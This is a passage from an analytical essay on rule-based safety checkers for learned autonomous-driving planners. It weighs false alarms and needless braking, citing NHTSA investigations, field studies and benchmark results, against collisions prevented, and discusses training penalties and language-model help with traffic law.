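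Short recordings have the same weakness. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares programs that warn when an end-to-end planner is heading for a collision. It sets them to give between 0.5 and 2 false alarms per minute, and explains that 50 minutes of driving is too little to measure a rate like one per hour. The planners were also poor, and their plans entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so the programs had many to detect.

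A low share of correct rejections does not by itself make a checker harmful, because a needless stop usually costs less than a crash. Let u be the probability that an unsafe plan leads to a crash if the car follows it, and q the probability that a needless rejection causes one. When unsafe plans are rare, the checker prevents more crashes than it causes as long as

p > fq / hu

So the question is how dangerous needless braking is.

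### What needless braking does on the road

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated hard braking by robotaxis from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 7,632 hard-braking events in a fleet of 1,194 cars. It also lists ten crashes to which the cars contributed, or about one for every 760 events. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

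If q is 1/760 and every unsafe plan would have caused a crash, the invented checker prevents more crashes than it causes as long as more than about one plan in 720,000 is unsafe. In the last row of the table, it prevents 9.5 crashes per million plans and causes 1.3, even though 99% of its rejections are wrong. But if only one in ten unsafe plans would have caused a crash, it prevents 0.95 per million and still causes 1.3. The false-alarm objection is therefore correct, but it may apply only when unsafe plans are much rarer than the 1% of correct rejections suggests.

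The Cruise ratio is only a rough guide to q. NHTSA counted every event above certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was justified. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) disputes the agency's conclusion and says the company's cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. It also identifies eight collisions that may be related. It traces the problem to wrong predictions about road users close behind, less precise sensing at short range, and misjudged dangers ahead. These are faults of the driving system as a whole, so a car can brake needlessly even if it has no separate checker.

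The amount of harm also depends on who is behind the braking car. NHTSA linked the robotaxi company Zoox to four collisions after unnecessary hard braking. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox says that in one of them, in Las Vegas in April 2024, a test car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. RSS would probably hold the motorcyclist responsible for following too closely, but the braking still helped cause the injury.

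Hiratsuka and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulation. Their brake prevented at-fault collisions in about 23 scenes per run, but other vehicles hit the car from behind in an average of 24 scenes, up from 15. Part of this increase may come from drives that would otherwise have ended earlier in a front collision. Three scenes in which the car had earned full marks without the brake also ended in at-fault collisions. The simulator does not give a car zero points for being hit from behind, so the brake improves the competition score even though the team considers it hazardous on a real road.

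Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars provides evidence over much longer distances. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,021 Cadillacs for nearly 12 million miles. Automatic braking, or a related system that strengthens the driver's own braking, acted about once every 10,000 miles. More than half of these events occurred at 10 mph or less and lasted no longer than 0.08 seconds. The cars braked automatically at full strength in 0.5% of the events, or about six times in total.

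Flannagan and colleagues looked for places where a car's system had acted repeatedly, which could indicate a bridge or sign that confused the sensors. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and car parks, and no two cars had the same one. They did not determine how many of the events were unnecessary.

Other models have done worse. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints about needless braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords, and lists 47 crashes that may be related. It also counted 475 reports and three crashes among about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. Complaints do not show how often needless braking happens per mile, because many drivers never complain and some complain about braking that was justified.

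However, automatic emergency braking has also halved rear-end crashes, according to a MITRE (2025) study of cars from the model years 2015 to 2023, reported in Ford Authority's *Automatic Emergency Braking Has Cut Rear-End Crashes In Half* (2025). But these systems assist human drivers, who cause many rear-end crashes. The same braking system would have fewer crashes to prevent around a planner that rarely hits the vehicle in front, and it might intervene needlessly just as often.

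As the planner improves, developers can make the envelope act later, which reduces f but also h, as in the last row of the emergency brake's table. They can also make each intervention gentler, which reduces q. In mildly risky situations, for example, Hiratsuka and colleagues' system only keeps the car from accelerating. Mosaic usually avoids a sudden stop by switching to its second planner.

How soon this becomes necessary depends on how fast planners improve. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that learned systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal gains. If that holds for driving, unsafe plans will remain common enough to justify a checker for a long time. The quality of the checker also seems to matter as much as the quality of the planner, since the same basic idea produced very different numbers of complaints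 and incidents in the Hondas and Cadillacs.

### Rules against learning in unfamiliar scenes

Developers could loosen the rules with more confidence if learned planners coped well with unforeseen situations. Le Large and colleagues collected results for several planners on nuPlan's ordinary scenes with reacting traffic and on interPlan's 80 unusual scenes. IDM is a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead.

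| Planner | Type | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rule-based | 77.33 | 31.20 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.37 | 36.96 |

Every planner lost more than half of its score. The Diffusion Planner beat IDM, a single formula, in ordinary scenes but did worse than IDM in unusual ones, so learning from more situations did not make it better than IDM at handling new situations.

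The results by type of scene only partly matched the usual expectations. FlowDrive*, the version of the learned planner with added post-processing, scored 78 when a pedestrian stepped into the road, compared with 54 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. For overtaking parked vehicles, the scores were 27 and 9. But in medium and dense traffic, where negotiation should matter most, PDM-Closed scored about 61 and FlowDrive* about 40. Both scored about 18 in roadworks. There were only ten scenes of each type, so one or two failures can change a score considerably.

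These tests evaluate whole planners, but an envelope can be useful even if its rules would make a poor planner. GatedVLA is a more direct test because it adds a braking rule to a recent learned planner. It builds on a vision-language model with four billion parameters that was already trained for driving. Without the rule, about a quarter of its drives ended in a front collision, and in 64% of these collisions the final plan contained no braking. Hiratsuka and colleagues suspect that the network relied too much on the car's own motion, the same causal confusion that affects other imitation planners. The results show that a large modern network can make errors simple enough for a one-line formula to catch, though a university team's single-camera planner is no guide to how often a Waymo or a Tesla makes this mistake.

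### Training on the rules

Developers can also build the rules into the training reward, so that the planner proposes fewer bad plans in the first place.

Another method pulls the network towards a rule-based planner. Goldsztejn and Brafman did this for their indoor robot before they added its run-time switch. They first filled the network's training memory with drives by a classical planner, with some random variation. They then trained the network to minimise

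L = −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(π(s) − πc(s))²

averaged over many situations s. Here π(s) is the network's action, πc(s) is the classical planner's action, and Q estimates the future reward. The second term makes it costly to depart from the classical planner, so the network does so only where it expects a sufficiently higher reward. Goldsztejn and Brafman report that this made training faster and more successful without any human demonstrations. They kept a fallback in the finished robot all the same.

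GIGAFlow, a car planner trained only on rewards in simulation, came within half a point of Mosaic on nuPlan with reacting traffic. FlowDrive, the best purely learned planner with open code, was nearly nine points behind. Training on rewards can therefore achieve nearly the same benchmark score as adding rules afterwards. But the systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rewards contributed. Le Large and colleagues give no interPlan score for GIGAFlow, and Agarwal gives no measurements of the gains from the penalties in GM's training.

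A rule trained in as a penalty provides no guarantee on the road, because under any finite penalty the planner may still break the rule when doing so gives a higher expected score. Suppose the planner loses 1,000 points for a collision and five for waiting for the next gap. A planner that maximises its expected score will pull out whenever it estimates the probability of a collision at less than 0.5%. Raising the collision penalty to 100,000 points lowers this limit to 0.005%, but the planner may then wait for a gap that never comes.

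Second, the network may break the rule in situations that were rare in training, as with the stop sign, and nothing in the car then checks its trajectory against the rule.

Rules taught through training are also harder to change. Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* accepts that developers may be able to steer an end-to-end system towards some regulatory rules, but doubts that regulators could dictate its exact behaviour. If a regulator increased the minimum gap for a merge, developers could update a checker by changing a number and doing some testing, but they would have to retrain a network, which might change its behaviour in situations unrelated to merging.

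Developers can use both methods together, as GM and Waymo do. But as the training gets better, fewer unsafe plans reach the checker, so a larger share of its rejections are needless.

### Rules from data and from language models

A developer can learn the limits from data instead of writing them by hand. The smallest change is to keep a readable rule and fit only its numbers to data, as Hiratsuka and colleagues did with their brake. An engineer can still read the rule and test whether 3 m/s² is a sensible threshold.

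*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* goes much further, using a learned monitor that estimates danger by predicting the planner's loss, the measure of error used in training. It could respond to hazards that nobody has named, which would help with both the coverage and the interface objections. But like DriveVer, it provides no stated limit. It also raises far more false alarms than the systems in ordinary cars. The lowest rate in the comparison was one false alarm every two minutes, or 30 per hour. At an average of 30 mph, the Cadillacs' braking systems acted about once in 320 hours, including when braking was justified.

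Language models could help extend the rules by drafting formal versions of traffic law. If engineers reviewed each draft and tested it on recorded traffic, the car would still have fixed limits, and engineers could add new ones faster than by writing them by hand. The difficult part would be defining the terms that legislators leave open. A law may let drivers cross a solid line to pass an obstruction, but a formal rule must specify whether a slow cyclist or a van that has stopped for ten seconds counts as one.

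Another proposal is to have a language model interpret the law while the car is driving. Waymo finds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own, so it uses them to give its planner hints, for example about an officer's hand signals. A checker could use the same kind of model to suspend the red-light rule when an officer waves the car through. A mistaken suspension would remove that limit at a busy junction. The developer could reduce this risk by letting the model suspend only traffic laws, not distance rules, so that a car that misread the officer would still have to stop for anyone in its path.
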